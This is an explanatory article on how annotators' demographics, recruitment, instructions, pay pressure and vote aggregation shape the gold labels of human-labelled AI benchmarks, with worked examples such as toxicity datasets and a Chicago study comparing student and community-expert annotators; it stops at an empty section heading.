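# Annotator demographic bias in human-labelled benchmark datasets, and how documentation should disclose it

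## What is a human-labelled benchmark, and who labels it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with answers attached, which researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Many benchmarks are human-labelled, meaning that their makers ask people to judge the items and treat those judgments as the correct answers. They do this for questions such as whether a comment is toxic or which of two chatbot replies is more helpful, which can't be checked the way a sum can be calculated or a computer program can be tested.

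An annotator is a person who assigns labels, and an item is one thing that gets a label, such as a comment, an image or a chatbot reply. The gold label is the single answer that a dataset treats as correct for an item. All the gold labels together are called the ground truth, though they are less certain than that term suggests. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, defines ground truth as the labels that researchers assume to be correct when they train and evaluate models.

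### From a comment to a score

Under a Reddit post about Ukrainian refugees joining the Pride parade in Warsaw, one user asked why Ukrainians thought it was fine to protest "in a country that isnt theirs". That comment is now a test item in a dataset of toxic comments (broadly, hateful, derogatory or offensive ones) in six languages. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) built the dataset, and *ToxiREX* describes the process in enough detail to follow the comment all the way through it.

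They began with almost 4.5 million comments on posts about fifteen major news events, and split the discussions into short chains of replies. There were too many to read, so they used GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI, to flag hate speech, and kept only the roughly 10% of chains that it flagged. An LLM then sorted these chains into rough categories so that the final sample would be varied. Both steps came before annotation, so LLMs influenced which comments the annotators saw. The final test set contained just under 3,000 comments, 499 of them in English.

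Three annotators then labelled each comment. They saw the thread much as it had looked on Reddit, with one comment highlighted, and first had to say whether that comment might be, or might come across as, toxic, polarizing or otherwise negative toward a person or group. If they said yes, they described what it implied and about whom. The consensus was that the Warsaw comment implies Ukrainian refugees behaved badly by joining a protest abroad. Annotators marked around half of the comments as possibly toxic, more than in most such datasets. Schouten and colleagues attribute this to the word "might" in the first question and to the LLM's pre-selection of comments.

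Aggregation then turns several annotators' labels into one gold label. Schouten and colleagues used a majority vote for the toxicity question, so two of three annotators determine the gold label and a dissenting third label is discarded. A dataset maker can also release disaggregated labels, one per annotator, and let users decide how to combine them. Google's Jigsaw unit did this with its Civil Comments dataset, in which 3 to 10 annotators saw most comments. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains that if seven out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, a model can learn to predict 70% instead of just "yes".

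Last, the gold labels serve as an answer key. Schouten and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the test comments and computed its F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a model flags harmless comments or misses toxic ones. GPT-4o scored 0.74 in English and 0.77 across all six languages. Guessing in proportion to how common each answer is would have scored 0.52 and 0.50. Strictly, the 0.74 measures how well GPT-4o's answers matched the majority vote of three particular people, rather than how well it recognises toxicity.

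### How far agreement can vouch for the labels

The usual defence of such labels is that the annotators agreed with each other. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because people who label carelessly will still agree quite often by luck, above all when one answer is much more common than the other. Most researchers therefore report inter-annotator agreement with a correction for chance. The best-known version for two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as

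κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which the two gave the same label, and p_e is the share on which they would have done so by chance.

Suppose two annotators label 100 comments, and each calls 10 toxic and 90 harmless. They agree on 88 comments, calling 4 toxic and 84 harmless. If they had labelled at random at the same rates, both would have chosen "toxic" for 1% of comments (0.1 × 0.1) and "harmless" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would have agreed on 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which means their agreement is a third of the way from chance to perfect. If each had called half the comments toxic, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

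For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), readers recorded what natural language processing (NLP) papers reported about their annotators. Pairs of readers agreed 88.7% of the time on whether a paper gave its annotators' country of origin, but their chance-corrected agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was slightly below zero. Hardly any paper gave the country, so readers would have agreed about as often by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is related to kappa, but it works for any number of annotators and tolerates missing labels. Fleiss' kappa, another related statistic, is for groups of three or more.

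According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a kappa above 0.6 is generally considered acceptable and one above 0.8 strong. Toxicity labels often fall below 0.6. In ToxiREX, Fleiss' kappa for the toxicity question ranged from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish, with English at 0.35. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) reached an alpha of 0.56 after three rounds of annotator training, and they list values between 0.46 and 0.64 for earlier toxicity datasets.

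High agreement between annotators would not show that their labels are correct either. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with labelled data in education, points out that a team of annotators can agree perfectly while sharing the same misconception. Suppose each comment in a set contains a phrase that outsiders take for friendly teasing but members of the group it mentions know as an insult. Three out-group annotators, who don't belong to that group, will mark the comments harmless, while three in-group annotators, who do, will mark them toxic. The two trios will produce opposite gold labels, even though each has perfect internal agreement.

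This is why a kappa from a small, uniform group of annotators needs careful reading. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) used comments labelled entirely by the two people who wrote the paper. They worked from one definition of toxicity, both knew the videos the comments were about, and agreed on 94% of cases, for a kappa of 0.87. This is good evidence that they applied their definition consistently, but no evidence of what anyone else would consider toxic.

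Payment can also produce agreement. According to Munir and colleagues, annotators on crowdsourcing platforms often report that they can lose their payment for an answer that differs from the expected one, so they have reason to guess what the client wants and give that. A dataset maker who wants a high kappa may also be tempted to hire people who resemble each other. Schouten and colleagues suspect that a mixed background lowers agreement, and mention that their Arabic annotators came from Morocco, Egypt and Jordan. Their results don't support this, since agreement was higher for Arabic (0.42) than for English, German or Dutch.

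### Who the annotators are

A dataset's annotator pool is everyone who labelled it. To find out who these people usually are, Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an LLM to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers at the main NLP conferences. In papers from 2022 to 2025, crowdworkers did 25% of the tasks, far less than they once had, and the papers' own authors did about 10%. Other groups that the paper named, such as students, experts, hired assistants and colleagues, did another 53%, which the audit doesn't break down further. About 8% of tasks had no indication of who did them, and the small remainder used a mixture. These shares are rough because the LLM's answers about who did the labelling matched the human-checked answers only 59% of the time.

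Crowdworkers do small tasks on an online platform, typically for a few cents each. Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, is the classic example. For *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, crowdworkers on a rival platform, Crowdflower, rated the toxicity of more than 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The dataset is unusual because it includes some demographic data about each worker.

Student pools are much smaller. Atil and colleagues hired six undergraduates in computer science or data science at $10 an hour, choosing them from Indian, Chinese and White backgrounds for diversity. The six labelled about 11,500 items, of which 982 became the test set for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models. Only three of the students were still available by the final stage. ToxiREX used students for four languages and experts for English and Dutch.

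Outside universities, much of the labelling now goes through data firms, which recruit contractors and sell the labels to AI developers. ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* reports that the hiring company Deel counted more than 70,000 people training AI systems for over 600 organisations in 2025. Their jobs ranged from basic annotation to expert feedback on medicine or economics.

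Two recent surveys give some idea of who does this work. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) draws on a survey of 914 annotators in the United States, all of whom worked on Outlier, a platform belonging to the data firm Scale AI. For *Data Work in Egypt* (2025), Raymond, Neveux and colleagues surveyed people in Egypt who take tasks from Microsoft's UHRS, Upwork, Microworkers and similar platforms.

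| | US annotators on Outlier | Egyptian platform workers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 58% | 24% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 31% | 74% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 84% | 70% |

Both groups are highly educated. The share of Outlier respondents with a bachelor's degree is twice the 42% in the US workforce as a whole. About two-thirds of the Outlier respondents were White, and only 7% gave studying as their main other activity. Pay differs most between the two countries. The Egyptian respondents earned $1.22 an hour on average. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median of $15 an hour from a survey of 160 US data workers employed through contractors, which the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, ran with the advocacy group TechEquity.

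None of these samples is neutral. Scale AI commissioned the Oxford Economics report (The National, *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key*, 2025), and a union has its own interest in asking about pay. Some of the Egyptian respondents' tasks, such as watching videos and clicking "like", are hardly annotation. The surveys also can't replace a description of the pool behind a given dataset. Still, the contrast in the table is too large for sampling to explain. A developer may never learn that moving a labelling job from one of these workforces to the other replaces a pool of mostly women, with a median age between 35 and 44, with one of mostly men under 35.

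### Why annotators disagree

A split vote can have three causes, and any of them could apply to the Warsaw comment. An annotator may make an error, such as misreading the question or clicking the wrong button. The comment may be ambiguous, because it is hard to tell whether the user is sneering or sincerely asking, and the same annotator might answer differently next week. Or two annotators may both read it as a complaint about refugees but disagree about whether it is hostile or an ordinary political opinion. A rough test is to show annotators the opposing label. Those who made an error will change their label, those who faced an ambiguous comment will accept that either label could be right, and those with a different view will keep their label.

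Researchers classify the causes of disagreement slightly differently. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reserves "error" for labels given for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, a misunderstood instruction or a fault in the interface, and treats everything else as genuine variation. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) makes the same distinction and names annotators' subjectivity as one of two main sources of valid variation. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement, add task design, because annotators can disagree when guidelines are vague or rating scales are fine-grained, as well as when the item itself is ambiguous.

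Plain error probably accounts for a minority of the disagreement, at least for subjective tasks. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis of two datasets of people's preferences about chatbot replies, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Schouten and colleagues individually reviewed the disagreements on 47 of their English comments. Depending on the question, the annotators had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of the comments. After they corrected slips and set aside answers that were different but equally correct, the figure was at least 72% on every question, and most of the remaining disagreement came from differing interpretations. For example, one comment attacked the US Republican Party, and the annotators could not agree whether its target was the party, Republicans in general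 or only Trump's far-right supporters. This result is suggestive, but the annotators were judging their own disagreements. All three had also already agreed that the 47 comments were toxic, so the exercise can't show how much disagreement about toxicity itself is error.

Other evidence suggests that some disagreement between annotators does not reflect different views. Xu and Jurgens report a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. People who contradict themselves that often will also contradict each other, even when they hold the same views. Working conditions probably add to the inconsistency. In the union's survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they had too little training, and over half of those working to a time estimate thought it was often too short for accurate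 work.

Disagreement from error and ambiguity is mostly random, so having more annotators per item averages much of it out, but this does not remove differences that follow group lines. Annotator demographic bias is a systematic difference in labels that comes from which demographic groups did the labelling. "Bias" is meant statistically and does not imply prejudice or carelessness. Demographic attributes are facts about annotators such as age, gender, ethnicity, nationality and education, while attitudes are their beliefs and values, such as their politics or how serious a problem they think hate speech is. If annotators over 50 called the Warsaw comment toxic less often than annotators under 30, a pool drawn from either age group would give biased labels, even if every annotator was honest and attentive and no outside standard could show which group was right. Groups can also label differently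 for reasons other than their views. People reading in their second language may miss sarcasm more often, which is error with a demographic pattern, and Xu and Jurgens note that an ambiguous text can lead annotators with different group identities to systematically different readings.

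## How does an annotator's background get into the ground truth?

Differences between groups of annotators reach the gold labels through the dataset makers' choices: whom to recruit, which categories to offer, what to ask, how to pay for answers, and how to settle split votes. Some of these choices magnify the differences and others hide them. Several also let the makers' own backgrounds influence the labels, although the makers are not counted as annotators.

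### Recruitment

Most filters on annotators are meant to ensure quality, but they also change the pool's demographics as a side effect. *Intentonomy* (2020), a dataset about the motives behind images, used only Mechanical Turk workers who had an Instagram account and passed a short test. After the first 100 tasks, it kept only the top annotators. The Instagram requirement probably made the pool younger. The test's effect is harder to guess, because someone who fails a test about motives may read people differently from whoever wrote it.

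Equipment also limits who can annotate. Munir and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most annotation tasks are unusable.

Dataset makers sometimes exclude people on purpose. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) had 18 volunteers mark events in real-world video as normal or abnormal. Some of the footage was violent, so the researchers excluded people from cultures very different from Spain's so that they could rely on their own sense of what would be too distressing. This was considerate, but it left a pool of only university-educated Spanish people. The researchers concede that such a group may share a view of what is abnormal.

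### Categories

Annotators can record only the distinctions that the form allows. Suppose a form had boxes for attacks on ethnicity and religion but none for attacks on refugees. An annotator who found the Warsaw comment hostile would have to tick a box that didn't fit or leave the comment unmarked, and nobody reading the dataset could tell whether a blank meant that the annotator had judged the comment harmless.

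In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), OpenAI acknowledges that much of its data on harmful content came from a US context and that it designed its categories to fit that data. Annotators outside the US therefore apply American distinctions even when they use the categories carefully.

Dataset makers can let other people choose the categories. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used 20 themes that community workers in New York had written for conversations about Covid-19 and vaccination. Crowdworkers then applied the themes, so the backgrounds of two separate groups went into each label. By contrast, a single annotator developed the categories of reasons why annotators disagree for *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), and wrote the guidelines for using them.

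### Taxonomies, spans and graphs

Some gold labels have more structure than a single category. An annotator may sort items into a taxonomy (a tree of categories and subcategories), mark a span (a stretch of text), or draw a graph, with arrows connecting claims to the reasons for them or causes to their effects. Annotators can disagree about a graph in many more ways than about a yes-or-no question, and designers rule out some of these disagreements before annotation starts.

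A dataset's annotation scheme limits what its annotators can record. According to *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), some argument datasets have labels only for claims and premises, while others have finer roles such as "proposal" and "observation". They also differ in which relations they allow between statements and whether an argument must form a tree. For *iTAG* (2026), annotators got a text with a fixed list of concepts and put a 1 in a grid wherever the text supported one concept as a direct cause of another. If the list for a text about crime and illness left out poverty, annotators could not record it as a cause of both.

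Annotators decide whatever the designers leave open. In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016), annotators rarely confused support with attack but often disagreed about whether a sentence was a claim or a premise, and about whether two statements were connected. The annotators who built *VisTaxa* (2025), a taxonomy of historical charts, repeatedly disagreed about when to split a category. One divided bar charts into subtypes, while the other two left them together because there were fewer than 20 examples.

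Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, collected the spans of text that annotators gave as reasons for their answers, and found systematic differences between age and ethnic groups. The 16 language models they tested matched the spans of older and/or White annotators best. A benchmark that scores a model's reasons against marked spans would therefore give different results depending on who marked them.

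A high agreement figure for a graph dataset may be weak evidence about these choices. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, report a kappa of 0.987. Their annotators were copying diagrams from published papers into text form, so the figure shows that they copied accurately. The researchers who wrote those papers had already decided which causes existed and how finely to divide them. Saklad and colleagues accept that many levels of detail would be valid for each diagram, so they tell the models how many nodes to produce.

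Agreement also depends on how researchers measure it. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the disagreement among annotators and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. When the annotations are graphs, researchers must first choose a measure of disagreement. Suppose one annotator says that a news article blames inflation on energy prices, war and wages, and another says energy prices and supply chains. A lenient measure counts this as full agreement because the lists overlap, while a strict one counts it as full disagreement because they aren't identical. The Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared causes divided by the number of distinct causes named, is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

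Huang, Weinig and colleagues (2026), in *From Variance to Invariance*, compared measures like these on real graphs of inflation stories and concluded that lenient ones overstate reliability. They took their initial categories from a study of US households and experts, then revised them in discussions with the annotators, ending with 26 categories. The annotators therefore had some influence on the categories, but all seven had studied economics and were between 24 and 30.

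### Instructions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive instructions. Descriptive instructions ask annotators for their own view, while prescriptive instructions ask them to apply the dataset makers' rule even if they disagree with it. A researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, but a social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

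To illustrate the difference, Röttger and colleagues had 60 crowdworkers in the UK label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They split the crowdworkers into three groups of ten men and ten women and gave each group different instructions.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
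| The same question about criteria, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking annotators about criteria made no difference by itself. Those given only a short definition agreed with each other as little as those asked for their personal opinions, and on much the same posts, so they were probably giving personal opinions too. This matters because some datasets provide only a short definition. Röttger and colleagues found that only five of eleven datasets of hate speech and other abuse closely followed either approach, applying set criteria or collecting personal opinions. In the others, it is hard to know whether the label "hateful" is based on a rule or an opinion.

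The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of guidelines for ordinary posts, since Röttger and colleagues used only tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. It also measured only overall agreement within each group of 20, so it can't show whether guidelines narrow the gaps between demographic groups, such as men and women.

Still, annotators' backgrounds matter at different points in the two approaches. Descriptive instructions put the annotators' own views into the labels, so recruitment matters most, while under prescriptive instructions it matters most who wrote the rule. If the guidelines said that denying immigrants a right to protest counts as hostility, annotators over 50 and under 30 might label the Warsaw comment identically. The dataset would then have no age bias in the statistical sense, but it would contain the guideline writer's view of immigration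 and protest. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in the prescriptive approach because anyone can read a published rule and object to it. They also warn that the choice of rule can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing it.

No guideline covers every case, so annotators have to use their own judgment in the gaps. Röttger and colleagues cite work by Sap and colleagues (2019) in which targeted prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not eliminate it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) reports that, among the prescriptive methods it reviews, only a project on antisemitism had annotators record which guideline they applied to each item. Without that record, nobody can later tell whether a label came from the guidelines or the annotator's own judgment.

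Examples in the instructions also influence what annotators write. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 language benchmarks for which crowdworkers wrote both the questions and the answers. On average, about 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one simple word pattern, as did about 61% of the questions the crowdworkers then wrote. In Quoref, for instance, many of the example questions began "What is the name", as did well over half of the crowdworkers' questions. In a comparison on two of the datasets, crowdworkers used the pattern much less often when the instructions contained no examples.

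Smaller models scored about 7% higher on questions that followed the pattern, and larger ones about 3% higher. These models are tiny by current standards, and the drop with size suggests that the effect on scores may be even smaller today. The finding about people doesn't depend on the models, but it covers only people who write items. It doesn't show whether examples steer people as strongly when they only label items.

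### Individual judgement

Annotators who read the same instructions still differ in what they know and how they interpret what they read. For example, they have to recognise a phrase as an insult before they can decide how serious it is. They also tend to favour certain labels. For *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), annotators judged how two pieces of text relate when no word such as "because" makes the relation explicit. In a sample of 100 items labelled by the same three people, each person favoured particular relations. The analysis attributed only 11% of their 300 labels to error.

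Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, showed that a model can pick up such habits. They used three language datasets for which crowdworkers had written the examples, and trained BERT, a standard language model of the time, in several ways:

- Telling the model who had written each example raised its accuracy on all three datasets, by between 1.6 and 4.2 percentage points.
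- The model could often work out the writer from the text alone. For the five most prolific writers in CommonsenseQA, it did so with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91.
- When the model had seen nothing by the writers it was tested on, its accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by up to 23 points compared with a random split of the data. On the other two datasets the results were mixed.

Part of such a drop could occur because some people write harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved a small share of a prolific writer's examples into the training data. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that writer's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had lacked familiarity with the writer's style more than the skill needed to answer the questions. On MNLI, the third and largest dataset, the change was marginal.

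These experiments provide evidence about individuals. Personal habits become annotator demographic bias only when they correlate with group membership, which the experiments don't test. But a few people wrote most of the examples in these datasets, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. When so few people write most of a dataset, one person's background can matter more than the demographic averages for the whole pool.

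Since then, researchers have started to model annotators. Xu and Jurgens recommend representing individual and group influences separately, because each requires a model to share information between annotators in a different way. Jury learning, one method of modelling annotators, predicts how a panel with a chosen demographic make-up would label an item. According to Munir and colleagues, changing the panel's make-up altered 14% of the method's toxicity classifications.

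### Pressure to give the expected answer

Annotators may withhold their views because a client can refuse to pay for an unexpected answer. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir and colleagues describe this pressure, particularly among workers in the Global South. If members of a group learn that they lose pay for honest answers, the labels stop showing how their views differ from other groups', and agreement rises even though the views haven't changed.

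Clients vary widely in how often they refuse payment. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021) looked at language tasks on Mechanical Turk and found that workers had recorded rejections from only 10 of 72 clients, but four of those 10 had rejected more than a quarter of the work. That is enough to make a worker cautious with an unfamiliar client, even if most clients pay for everything.

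Incentives can change labels without any threat. *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (2016) describes an experiment in which crowdworkers labelled emotions under differently worded incentives, with about 95 workers in each group. On difficult items, workers who got only an appeal to their honesty agreed with each other least, and significantly less than workers under three of the other incentives. The wording had no detectable effect on workers' self-reported understanding of the task or effort. The researchers derived the correct answers from the workers' combined labels, so the experiment can't show whether the higher agreement came from better judgment or from better guesses about what others would say.

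*The Consensus Trap* reports findings and makes a normative argument, which should be assessed separately. Munir and colleagues searched seven computing conferences from 2020 to 2025, narrowed 30,897 records to 346 papers and grouped the content of those papers into themes. This is good evidence that the problems they describe recur across many studies, but the review does not estimate how many datasets have these problems, and it leaves out journals and regional conferences.

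Some individual findings can also be interpreted in more than one way. The review reports that volunteers were 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers on specialised data, but it attributes this to their motivation in one place and to their lived experience in another. The two explanations would call for different remedies.

The normative argument is that treating disagreement as noise is unjust to people with minority views, and that dataset makers should map the range of human judgments instead of seeking one right answer. Someone could accept every finding about pay and still reject this argument for some purposes, since a company that has to apply one published policy to every post, for example, needs one answer per post.

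### Checking labels that a model made

Increasingly, a model proposes a label and an annotator accepts or corrects it. Munir and colleagues report that annotators who work this way are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree, and that people only spot-check datasets with millions of items.

Schroeder and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from the New York conversations without help, and other groups of five did so after seeing GPT-4's suggested labels. The majority vote matched 40% of GPT-4's labels among unassisted annotators and 81% to 87% among those who saw the suggestions, depending on how the screen presented them. The number of excerpts labelled "Basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19 with suggestions. Annotators who saw the suggestions felt more confident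 but didn't save any time.

The effect on the benchmark score was just as large. The same GPT-4 answers had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unassisted gold labels and 0.79 against the gold labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, improved from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Both models are old now, but a newer model's suggestions would presumably be more plausible, and so at least as easy to accept.

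Gutiérrez and colleagues reached the more reassuring conclusion that a model's suggestions had not distorted their Spanish volunteers' judgment. Each volunteer divided ten videos into segments, five from scratch and five starting from the model's suggestions. The suggestions cut the average time by 23%. The researchers measured similarity with adjusted mutual information, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67 with suggestions. The researchers based their conclusion on similarity to the consensus, which hardly differed, at 0.64 with suggestions and 0.63 without.

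That inference is weak because three of the six people whose labels formed each video's consensus had seen the model's suggestions. If those three had all moved toward the model, the consensus would have moved too. Schroeder and colleagues had a better baseline because it came from people who never saw a suggestion. Marking the boundaries of events may also leave less room for influence than interpreting what someone meant, so both results could be right for their own tasks.

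Neither experiment was designed to test whether suggestions shrink the differences between demographic groups. They probably would, since every annotator sees the same suggestion. The gold labels would then depend less on the annotators' backgrounds and more on what the model had learned.

### Adjudication and aggregation

When annotators disagree, some dataset makers adjudicate, meaning someone examines the disagreement and decides. For *ClimateCause* (2026), a dataset of causal relations in climate reports, two annotators worked separately, and the makers then compared their results and corrected slips and breaches of the guidelines. The makers kept a relation that only one annotator had marked if the other had marked very similar ones elsewhere, assuming that the other had missed it because the task was demanding. They also kept relations hidden in abbreviations, assuming that the other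 annotator hadn't known what the abbreviation stood for. They sent only the remaining cases to a third annotator and a majority vote.

These assumptions are reasonable for abbreviations in climate reports. They would be riskier for toxicity, because an annotator who leaves a comment unmarked may have missed an insult, or may have understood it and thought it harmless. The adjudicator has to decide which, and their own background affects the decision.

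Dataset makers can also remove the disagreement altogether. For *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (2025), people first judged how likely an event was, given a news article. They disagreed so much that the researchers discarded the labels and attached an explanation to each event. Agreement then improved. The new task was easier, but it no longer measured what people would conclude from the article by themselves.

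Most often, makers simply count votes. Suppose that 80% of a large pool belongs to group A and 20% to group B, and that a comment strikes 30% of group A and 70% of group B as toxic. An annotator drawn at random will call it toxic with probability

p = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38

If three annotators are drawn independently, and each has a probability p of about 0.38 of calling the item toxic, at least two will call it toxic with probability p²(3 − 2p), which is about 0.32. Majority voting therefore moves the result further toward group A's usual answer, "not toxic", and adding annotators moves it further still.

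| Pool | One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All group A | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 80% A, 20% B | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Half A, half B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All group B | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

This is why hiring more people from the same pool doesn't reduce demographic bias, though it works well against random error. With very many annotators from the 80/20 pool, the gold label would almost always be "harmless" and would look extremely reliable.

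The make-up of individual panels also matters. If three random annotators label each item, about 51% of items (0.8 cubed) get nobody from group B, so even the disaggregated labels for those items contain no view from that group. Group B has a majority on only about 10% of panels. These calculations don't show that 0.50 is the right answer and 0.32 the wrong one. An evenly split pool gives group B more weight than its share of this population, which might be justified if the comment is about group B but is hard to justify otherwise.

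Munir and colleagues go further and say that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. Majority voting does tend to favour the most common view in a pool of annotators, but which view that is depends on the pool. The surveyed US annotators on Outlier were mostly women, while the Egyptian platform workers were mostly men. Where men and women disagree about an item, majority voting could therefore favour women's usual answer in the US pool and men's in the Egyptian one.

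## What happens when the annotators are students?

University researchers often use students as annotators because they are nearby and cheap, and can come in for training. Dataset builders interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) said choosing annotators was the biggest decision in managing them, and seven said cost and time kept them from using experts regularly. Many universities also have a system for recruiting research participants. For *Monitoring stance towards vaccination in twitter messages*, researchers hired four student assistants and recruited other annotators through Radboud University's participation system, offering a ten-euro voucher or one course credit for an hour's work. The participants read a manual and did a short practice round with feedback. In six weeks, 65 annotators labelled 8,259 tweets.

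Students are younger and better educated than most people. *Do Student Samples Provide an Accurate Estimate of the General Public?* (Hanel and Vione, 2016) reports an average age of 22 for students and 43 for everyone else in survey data from 59 countries. Annotators from a single course also share a town and a field of study, like the six computing students who labelled TRuST or the seven economics graduates and students who drew graphs of inflation stories. A paper that describes its annotators only as "students" doesn't disclose their ages, education, location or field of study.

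Student annotators sometimes share a teacher, who may have written the guidelines. For *The SFU Opinion and Comments Corpus*, a dataset of news comments, a research assistant and her supervisor labelled the same comments to measure agreement. Such agreement partly reflects how well an assistant has learned to read as the supervisor does. *Student Samples in Research* (Basil, 2024) discusses an old worry that students comply with authority more than other people do, for which the evidence is mixed. If they do, their compliance would help when annotators have to apply a rule, but it would distort the labels when the researcher wants the annotators' own opinions.

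### Gang-related tweets from Chicago

Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, compared two student annotators with two annotators who knew the community. The annotators marked 1,851 tweets with images for aggression, loss and substance use. The tweets came from 173 users, whom the researchers had found through the Twitter contacts of Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old Chicago gang member who died in 2014.

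A violence prevention organisation in Chicago chose the experts, a community member and an outreach worker, both African American and in their twenties. The researchers deliberately didn't tell them how to define the three labels. The students, one African American and one White, were women in their early twenties taking a master's degree in social work. During two weeks of training, they observed twenty of the users on Twitter for a week and then labelled 100 practice posts for a trainer to review.

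| Share of tweets marked | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Expert 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Expert 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

Both students saw far less aggression than either expert. When the researchers merged each pair's labels, the students had marked 6.7% of tweets as aggressive and the experts 23.6%. The merged labels conflicted on 19% of tweets, and in about 95% of those cases only the experts had seen aggression. These figures imply that the students also marked about a quarter of the tweets the experts marked as aggressive. On loss, by contrast, the two pairs' labels had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match.

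Raw agreement would have made the students look more reliable than the experts. The two students disagreed about aggression on only 5.7% of tweets, compared with 13.4% for the two experts, but this was because the students rarely used the label. The correlation between the students' labels was 0.23, compared with 0.54 for the experts. If a tweet counted as aggressive only when both annotators in a group labelled it that way, the students would mark about 1% of tweets as aggressive and the experts about 10%.

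In interviews, the experts said they had recognised a handmade card in one photo as the kind people send from prison, and the faces in a drawing as those of local rappers who had been killed. They could also tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows affiliation, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. Hand gestures appeared in 572 tweets, and the pairs disagreed about aggression on about 42% of these. The students' labels alone did not reveal the problem, since a gesture made students neither more likely to disagree with each other nor more likely to mark aggression. Hiring more students with the same knowledge would probably not have revealed it either.

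Knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts marked aggression readily because overlooking a real threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, while the students may have played it down to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. The experts also admitted to choosing the wrong label in some cases. The students were not more lenient about everything. When the pairs disagreed about substance use in a tweet that pictured a joint, the students were nearly always the ones who had marked it.

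The experiment had two people in each group and prepared the groups differently, so it can't estimate how much students and experts differ in general. It does show that trained annotators can miss most of what local people see. That would matter for research on patterns in aggressive tweets. *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth* (Patton, Rambow and colleagues, 2018) found that aggressive tweets increased in the two days after expressions of loss. Labels like the students' would mark few tweets as aggressive, leaving little data in which to find such a pattern.

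### Students and crowdworkers

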